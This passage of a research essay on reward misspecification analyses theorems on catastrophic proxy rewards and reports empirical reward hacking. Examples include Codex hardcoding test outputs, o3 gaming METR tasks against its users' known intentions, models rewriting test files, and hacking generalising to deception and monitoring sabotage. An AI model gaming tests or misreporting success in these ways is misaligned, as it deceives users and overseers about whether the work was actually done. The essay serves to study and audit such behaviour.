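One optimiser multiplies the probability of each state $x$ by $e^{kg(x)}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With $k=1/\tau$, this gives the best policy under the usual language-model penalty.

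An observed reward is catastrophic if every optimiser eventually brings the expected true reward down to its lowest possible value from every starting distribution that gives each state a nonzero probability. It is $\eta$-catastrophic if the expected true reward always ends at $\eta$ or below. In the three-state example, observed rewards of 1, 0.6 and 1.2 for A, B and C are catastrophic, because C is the only optimum. If C's observed reward is 1 instead, they are not catastrophic, because an optimiser might settle on A.

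Suppose that both rewards are continuous and rise with every attribute, and that the attributes can take only a limited range of values. Call a state efficient if no possible state has more of one attribute without having less of another. Fully optimising any such reward leads to an efficient state. Cross and colleagues prove that each efficient state is the only optimum of some such reward. So an $\eta$-catastrophic reward exists exactly when some efficient state has a true reward of $\eta$ or less.

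Neth's second example shows how this depends on the weights. The true reward is still $x+y$, but the observed reward is now $x+wy$.

| Weight $w$ | Final $x$ | Final $y$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.05 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Halving the weight on $y$ loses less than 3 percent of the true reward, but a weight of 0.05 is as bad as leaving $y$ out. A reward that counts every attribute still gives some protection, because no efficient state has a true reward below 4.25, while the worst possible state has a true reward of 0. Cross and colleagues find that such a reward can be fully catastrophic only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape.

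Their example is a restaurant run by an agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the agent gives enough weight to the number of meals, it buys the cheapest ingredients and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

### One wrong score

Cross and colleagues also consider designers who test an observed reward by comparing its scores with true scores. In the simplest version, there are $N$ possible states and both rewards lie between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best imaginable outcome. Passing the test guarantees that the two rewards differ in at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states.

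If no state is perfect and the states are not all equally good, a catastrophic reward can pass exactly when $\beta\ge1/N$. This means one error is enough, because it can give the worst state a score of 1.

The paper's example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. Turning slows a train, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting | True reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
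| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn | 0 | 1 |

The observed reward matches the true reward in three of the four settings, but an agent that maximises it crashes the trains. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and the test would have to rule out an error in any of them.

Perfect states make a catastrophic reward harder to construct. A perfect state with a correct score of 1 is already at the top, so some optimiser could settle there. A catastrophic reward must therefore mis-score every perfect state. If the true reward takes at least three different values, it must also mis-score at least one other state to put a bad one on top. With $m$ perfect states, the condition becomes

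$$\beta\ge\frac{m+1}{N}.$$

If 10 of 100 states are perfect, for example, a catastrophic reward needs 11 errors.

This tolerance does not rule out serious harm, because one error can still tie the worst state with the perfect ones. Containment then fails, and an agent that chose evenly among the 11 top states would end up in the worst one 9 percent of the time.

In a continuous world, even that protection disappears. A state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and both rewards are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. The designers sample states from some smooth distribution, and a reward passes the test if the probability that it differs from the true reward by more than a tolerance $\alpha$ is below $\beta$. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic reward can always pass, however small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. They start from the true reward and lower its highest values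 slightly, staying within the tolerance. At the worst state they then add a spike that reaches 1 but is so narrow that the designers would rarely sample it, and they add a narrow dip elsewhere so that the reward also reaches 0. Perfect states don't prevent this, because the tolerance allows the reward to underrate all of them slightly.

If designers knew the worst state, they could always include it in the test. That would rule out a complete catastrophe, but a spike right beside that state would be almost as bad.

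### How much information a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a reward must convey about the designers' preferences before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. The designers choose the observed reward first. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected observed reward.

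Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe less strictly than Cross and colleagues do. Their benchmark is the best policy that uses no information about the environment or the true reward. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A very capable robot that maximised an arbitrary reward could do far more damage. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two cases.

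In their simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability $s$, and the agent can bring it about with probability $a$, all independently. For the agent to end in a safe outcome with some higher probability $v$, the observed reward must carry at least

$$\frac1a\left[v\log_2\frac vs+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-s}\right]$$

bits of information about the true reward. The part in brackets is what it takes to pick out a safe outcome more reliably than chance. The factor $1/a$ is there because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The reward must therefore cover many alternatives, like a contingency plan that lists what to aim for if the first choices are unavailable.

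The minimum depends heavily on $s$ and $a$. Suppose the agent can reach one outcome in a million and should be safe half the time. If 1 percent of outcomes are safe, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is easy to supply. If only one outcome in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ is safe, the minimum is about 60 gigabytes.

Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers in practice. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, where an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They guess that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. They also fear that if the reward counts outages and simulation tests passed, the agent could reduce outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and pass the tests by changing the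 simulator. Designers could correct either fault after seeing it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning one reveals nothing about another. Human preferences are much more structured. For example, the one-sentence rule that two trains must never collide is enough to identify every crash among a million switch settings. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by grouping outcomes into known clusters that share the same reward. They argue that the amount of information would still be enormous if similar outcomes are reachable in the same circumstances. But the clusters are still independent, so the calculation leaves out any rule that covers many clusters. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation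 to future work.

### Weaker optimisation can still help

The same paper proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designers can supply, some observed reward within that limit lets the agent do better than the best uninformed policy at some strength of optimisation. The theorem assumes that the exponential optimiser described above starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and that these policies sometimes differ in true return.

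To prove their theorem, Marklund and colleagues construct an observed reward by shrinking the true reward and adding independent noise. When optimisation is very weak, the noise has no effect on average, so the expected true return starts to rise at a rate proportional to how much the starting policies vary in true return. The theorem doesn't guarantee a large gain or show how to find the right optimisation strength, and it applies to a suitably constructed observed reward rather than to every one.

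The railway example shows why the starting point matters. The table gives the expected true reward when the exponential optimiser maximises the faulty reward from two starting points. All four settings are equally likely in the first, while in the second crashes are rare and the other three settings are equally likely.

| Power $k$ | Crash in 1 of 4 cases at the start | Crash in 1 of 1,000 cases at the start |
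|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 60 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

If crashes are rare at the start, moderate optimisation mostly sends both trains straight, and the true reward comes close to its maximum of 0.9 before crashes come to dominate. If crashes are common at the start, even weak optimisation does harm. The initial correlation between the two rewards is 0.99 when crashes are rare and −0.13 when they are common. A designer who checked this correlation would rightly reject the corrupted reward in the second case, but might trust it too much in the first.

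*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a numerical example with five possible outputs. When the errors were on rare, bad outputs, the true reward rose to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 as optimisation got stronger. When the largest error was on an output that was already common, the true reward fell from the start. Limiting the optimiser to a small family of policies didn't prevent this, and one policy it selected had an observed reward of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04. The largest overestimate was 0.9 in both cases, so no one could have predicted the difference from its size alone.

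### Whether training would produce such a reward

Cross and colleagues show that a catastrophic reward can pass a test, but they don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. They describe the spiked reward in their proof as unnatural and expect most natural rewards that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating that likelihood would require an assumption about which rewards training tends to produce. There is evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, which might make isolated spikes rare, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it.

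The harm a small mismatch can do also depends on how many states the agent can choose from. Suppose an accident replaces one randomly chosen score in the railway example with a random number between 0 and 1. The crash gets the highest score only if its score is the one replaced and the new score is above 0.9, which has a probability of 2.5 percent.

Suppose there are a million settings, the best has a true reward of 0.9, and 1 percent of the scores are replaced by random numbers between 0 and 1. About 1,000 of the 10,000 false scores will be above 0.9, so the agent is almost certain to choose a mis-scored setting. It is very unlikely to choose the worst one, and on average its true reward will be that of a setting picked at random.

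The harm from errors like these depends on how good a typical state is. The agent may still do fairly well if good states are common, as in the easy environments of Everitt and colleagues. But if almost all reachable outcomes are nearly worthless, as Marklund and colleagues assume, random errors can be disastrous even if none of them affects the worst state's reward.

An error can also do harm without changing which output is best. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), training can stall near a bad output if the model already produces it more often than the best output, and if the bad output's observed reward is above the model's current average but below the best output's. Containment can hold here, so the harm comes from slow training.

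### Being wrong rarely and being wrong by little

If the observed and true rewards differ by at most $\alpha$ in every state, the earlier bound limits the regret of a one-step choice to $2\alpha$. The continuous theorem of Cross and colleagues differs only in allowing larger errors with a probability below $\beta$. With $\alpha=0.01$, however rare these larger errors are, they raise the worst possible regret from 0.02 to 1, because full optimisation leads to the states with the highest observed rewards even if almost no other procedure would reach them.

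Omitting an attribute can produce a large error in many states at once. In Neth's second example, the observed reward $x$ is too low by $y$. Since the errors only lower the observed reward, the regret is at most the error at the true optimum, 3.32, and is actually 2.40. If the true reward could fall without limit as $y$ fell, the errors would also be unlimited, which is how Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can derive unlimited harm.

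Tests on sampled states show how often errors occur, but they can't rule out a large error in an unsampled state. If the rewards are smooth, we can bound the error in every state. Suppose neither reward changes by more than $K$ per unit of distance, every state lies within a distance $h$ of one the designers have checked, and the rewards differ by at most $\alpha$ in every checked state. Then they differ by at most $\alpha+2Kh$ in any state.

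For states on a line from 0 to 1, with $K=10$, $h=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.01$, 500 evenly spaced checks limit the error to 0.03 and the regret to 0.06. If each state consists of ten numbers from 0 to 1, a grid with the same spacing needs about $10^{27}$ checks.

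## Whether trained agents can be judged by optimal policies

Training rarely produces an optimal policy, so designers have to judge an agent by its scores and sometimes by a theorem about its reward. To conclude that the agent does what they want, they may rely on any of three inferences:

- from a high observed return to a high true return
- from a condition on the two rewards to a property of the optimal policies
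- from the optimal policies to the policy that training produced.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report a case in which a coding agent earned a high observed return and a low true return, even though the two rewards shared an optimal policy. They gave agents large programming tasks, such as writing a C compiler. The agents could run one set of tests, which checked single features. A hidden set checked the same features in combination and stood in for the true reward. A correct compiler passes both sets, so it is optimal for both rewards. But Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote a program that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests and looked them up. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. This program wasn't optimal even for the observed reward, since a correct compiler would have passed every visible test. Earlier in the same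 run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but the search procedure chose the lookup program because it scored higher on the visible tests.

The theorems about agreement cover only the second inference, and only under their assumptions. The exact conditions depend on the transitions, so a condition that holds in a simulator can fail in the real environment.

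### When the agent is nearly optimal

Containment guarantees zero regret for an agent with the highest possible observed return. The formula with fines extends this to an agent that falls a little short. Under either reward, the potential terms add up to the best possible return, so a policy loses exactly the fines on the actions it takes:

$$\text{observed shortfall}=\sum_{s,a}F^\pi(s,a)\,f_{\text{observed}}(s,a),\qquad \text{regret}=\sum_{s,a}F^\pi(s,a)\,f_{\text{true}}(s,a).$$

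If no action's true fine is more than $\kappa$ times its observed fine, then

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\kappa\times\text{observed shortfall}.$$

In the three-state example with observed rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6, $\kappa$ is the factor of 2.5 found earlier, so an agent whose observed return is within 0.1 of the best has a regret of at most 0.25.

To use this bound, designers need to know the best possible observed return. For a pass/fail reward, this is 1 if some answer always passes. In most other tasks they don't know it, and they can't infer it from a plateau in training. They also need a finite $\kappa$. If the observed reward doesn't penalize some wrong action, as with a program that passes every visible test by looking up the answers, no finite $\kappa$ exists and the bound is useless.

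### Why training may end somewhere else

Training can't reinforce what the agent never tries. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment where this sometimes helped the designers. A language model must combine a few numbers into an expression with a given value. One file holds the puzzle and the model's answer, and another tests the answer. The model can change either file, so it can pass the test without solving the puzzle. The observed reward is 1 for passing the test, apart from a small reward for correct formatting. The true reward, which Khalifa and colleagues used only for evaluation, is 1 for solving the original puzzle.

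A policy that always rewrites the test is optimal for the observed reward. But when Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models directly on this reward, only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers conclude that most of these models had no strong initial tendency to cheat.

A network may also be too limited to represent the optimal policy. Suppose a model labels messages to a hospital as routine or urgent, and one message in ten is urgent. The observed reward is 1 for each correct label. The true reward is 0 for a correct label, −1 for mislabelling a routine message and −20 for mislabelling an urgent one. Perfect labelling is the only optimal policy under each reward, so containment holds. But a model that can't tell the messages apart has to treat them all alike. Labelling them all routine has an observed return of 0.9 per message and a true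 return of −2. Labelling them all urgent has an observed return of 0.1 and a true return of −0.9. Training on the observed reward therefore favours labelling every message routine, even though this has the lower true return.

Containment carries over to a limited set of policies if the set includes at least one policy that is optimal for the observed reward among all policies. The policies in the set that do best on the observed reward are then also optimal for it among all policies, and so optimal for the true reward. Without such a policy, containment is not guaranteed to carry over.

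An agent can fail in a new environment even if it received the correct reward throughout training. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

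In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the changed levels, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent. More varied training can fix this failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins in any position.

### Whether agents pursue reward

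The CoinRun agent earned high reward but apparently wasn't pursuing the coin it was rewarded for reaching. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that this is normal. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and the resulting agent need not pursue reward or even represent it. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy usually assume that the agent tries every action in every state many times, which no agent does in a large environment. So the existence of a highly rewarded exploit is weak evidence about how an agent will behave if it has never encountered that exploit.

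The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* describes a reply in which the writer gwern says that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest cases are agents that predict the reward of each plan and pick the plan with the highest predicted reward.

Another reply is that stronger optimisation favours agents that pursue reward. A habit such as running right fails once training includes enough different levels, but finding out what earns reward and doing it works in all of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that goals of this kind are plausible because they are simple and generalise well across training. Turner's argument is also weaker for language models, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts.

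Still, an agent can approach the optimal policy for the observed reward without caring about reward. Where the grader is right, an agent that wants to do the task well behaves the same as one that wants the grader's approval, so we can't tell them apart by their scores.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that required a tool the copies had to promise a supervisor not to use. The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

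| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second task, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also used the method on harmless choices of coding style. On average across 14 evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the evidence from some evaluations was mixed.

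This is good evidence that longer training made behaviour depend more on beliefs about reward, at least in this run. It doesn't show that the model valued reward for its own sake, because a model that sought approval as a means to something else would score the same. That distinction matters less for prediction, since a model like the late snapshot will probably look for whatever it thinks earns reward in a new environment. The optimal policy for that reward is therefore a reasonable guide to such a model's behaviour, though it would be a poor guide to the CoinRun agent's.

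### How often frontier models hack their rewards

Measured rates of reward hacking range from under 1 percent to over 80 percent, partly because researchers choose very different tasks and count different things. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. On HCAST, a large set of tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30 percent, and on one task o3 eventually hacked in every run. The difference may be because the whole scoring function was visible to o3 on RE-Bench, but those tasks may also have been harder.

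METR's staff reviewed suspicious runs by hand, choosing those with unusually high scores on RE-Bench and those that another model flagged on HCAST. In a comparison on an earlier model, each method missed cases that the other found, so the true rates may be higher.

o3 often seemed able to recognize that its plans went against the user's intentions. When METR asked it whether one of its plans followed those intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten. Asking it not to cheat hardly helped. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for one task, where o3 planned to hack in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, 80 percent when told not to cheat and 70 percent when told not to reward hack. METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so the ten-point difference could easily be due to chance.

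Later measurements cover newer models and use other checks. Rogero reports a study by Cursor, the maker of a coding tool. Zhao and colleagues include their own earlier experiments on speeding up small programs for graphics processors.

| Model | Task | Check on true success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | HCAST | People reviewed flagged runs | Hacked in 0.7% of runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixing bugs in SWE-bench Pro | Another model read 731 runs | 63% of successful fixes retrieved a known solution |
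| GPT-5.1-Codex | Faster graphics programs | Speed of a full training job | 70.5% hacking rate |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Faster graphics programs | Speed of a full training job | 81.0% hacking rate |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Faster graphics programs | Speed of a full training job | 84.0% hacking rate |

The last three rates use a loose definition of hacking. Zhao and colleagues counted any case in which the small program became faster on its own but the full job did not, which could include a genuine improvement to a minor part of the job. The trend over time is more informative. The gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8 after 100.

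In their compiler and database tasks, deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together. They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and without their tests. It passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The tests used to develop it had contained only valid programs, so the observed reward didn't measure whether it rejected invalid ones, and the true reward suffered without any cheating.

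It is unclear whether more capable models hack more. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in more capable models, and *EvilGenie* (2025) found a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models. According to Rogero, Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, apart from OpenAI's GPT models. Task difficulty may explain some of this disagreement. *EvilGenie* can't rule out that hacking has only moved to harder tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which focuses on problems that frontier models solve only some of the time, finds that the models tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it.

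### What models learn from exploitable rewards

A model's earlier training can determine whether it exploits a faulty reward. In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues first trained their models to imitate about 15,600 puzzle solutions by o4-mini, a stronger model. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and 1.2 percent of these passed by cheating. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat without the imitation training, cheated in 96.3 percent of cases.

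When the researchers removed the cheating examples before the imitation stage, the model hardly ever cheated and solved about 78 percent of the puzzles. Both runs had the same environment, observed reward and true reward, so no condition on the rewards could have predicted the difference. Llama3.1-8B, which is from a different model family, did not learn to cheat even after imitating the contaminated solutions.

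Training a model to hack rewards can also change how it behaves elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, before and after other researchers had trained it to hack rewards. On average, its coding style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points before the training and 86 points after. In the same comparison on another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose less, from 2 to 15 points.

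Rogero recounts a more worrying effect that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Models that learned to hack rewards became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Later training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable worked better, though the reasons are poorly understood and the method has gaps. This method can work without changing the reward, so what a model learns from a reward depends on the context in which the model earns it.

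Training a model to have good character before reinforcement learning may not be enough to prevent hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares versions of gpt-oss-20b with and without this character training, after reinforcement learning in exploitable coding environments. The character training did not prevent hacking on separate tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions.

### Better performance from meaningless rewards

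In some experiments, training on the observed reward helped even though the best policy for that reward was useless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
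| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Every policy is optimal when rewards are random, and the law of Rad and colleagues predicts no systematic change in this case because Youden's index is zero. When wrong answers are rewarded, an optimal policy gets every training question wrong.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how much one update can raise a word's probability. The limit is proportional to the current probability. If it is 20 percent, a word with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, but one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. They argue that this strengthens habits the model already has, which raises accuracy if those habits help. For example, Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code without running it, and the share of answers that did this rose from 65 to over 90 percent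 under meaningless rewards. Models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2, often gained nothing.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, which is that the model had already seen the test problems and training brought out memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this idea by identifying network layers involved in the switch from reasoning to memorised answers.

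Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They prove bounds on the effect of clipping and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal. Clipping makes the model's answers less varied, which does not by itself make them more accurate. They also found gains in Llama and QwQ models, so they doubt that contamination of the Qwen models is the whole explanation. They cite other researchers who found that random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

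The cause remains unsettled, but none of these explanations requires the reward to be informative. An increase in true return during training is therefore weak evidence that the reward is informative. Training a second copy of the agent on random rewards would be a useful control.

### An audit of one trained agent

Suppose an auditor receives the Qwen model that cheated in 96.3 percent of cases but does not know how it behaves. The auditor's questions need different kinds of evidence.

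| Question | Evidence needed | Answer for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Is it close to the best observed return? | Observed reward and its known maximum | Yes |
| Is its true return high? | True rewards for a sample of its answers | No, it solves at most about 4% of puzzles |
| Did the two rewards agree before reinforcement learning? | True rewards for a sample of the earlier model's answers | Almost always |
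| Do the rewards share an optimal policy? | Knowledge of the environment | Yes, if every puzzle has a solution |
| Does containment hold? | Knowledge of the environment | No |
| Does it cheat on other tasks? | True rewards for a sample of answers to those tasks | Often |

Nearly every answer passes under the observed reward. Since nothing earns more than a pass, the auditor knows that the model is almost optimal for that reward. But a model that solved every puzzle would have the same record.

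An auditor can determine the true reward by checking the arithmetic independently. Checking ten random answers would almost certainly reveal this model's cheating, but showing that a model rarely cheats takes a larger sample. If 300 random answers include no cheating, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. The answers have to come from the final model, because the earlier one hardly cheated. The auditor could also inspect the solutions that the model imitated. If 1.2 percent of them cheat, a random sample of 100 would include no cheating about 30 percent of the time, and a sample of 250 about 5 percent of the time.

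To check containment, the auditor has to know what the model can do, which here includes changing the test and puzzle files. A policy that rewrites the test earns the full reward without solving anything, so containment fails, and the auditor can prove this without any samples. Knowing what the model can change also makes its behaviour easy to test. In this environment, a wrong answer can pass only if the model has altered the test or the puzzle, so comparing the files with the originals finds every such case without needing the true reward. If the developers made both files read-only, a pass would require a correct answer and containment would hold, as long as the test had no other fault.

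For other tasks, the auditor needs new samples. Khalifa and colleagues tried the model on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and hid some of the tests. A second model classified 38 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests as exploits, compared with 3 percent before any of this training. Most exploits took a new form, in which the model wrote the expected outputs into its program. Penalising cheating on the number puzzles during training reduced the share of exploits on HumanEval to 15 percent.
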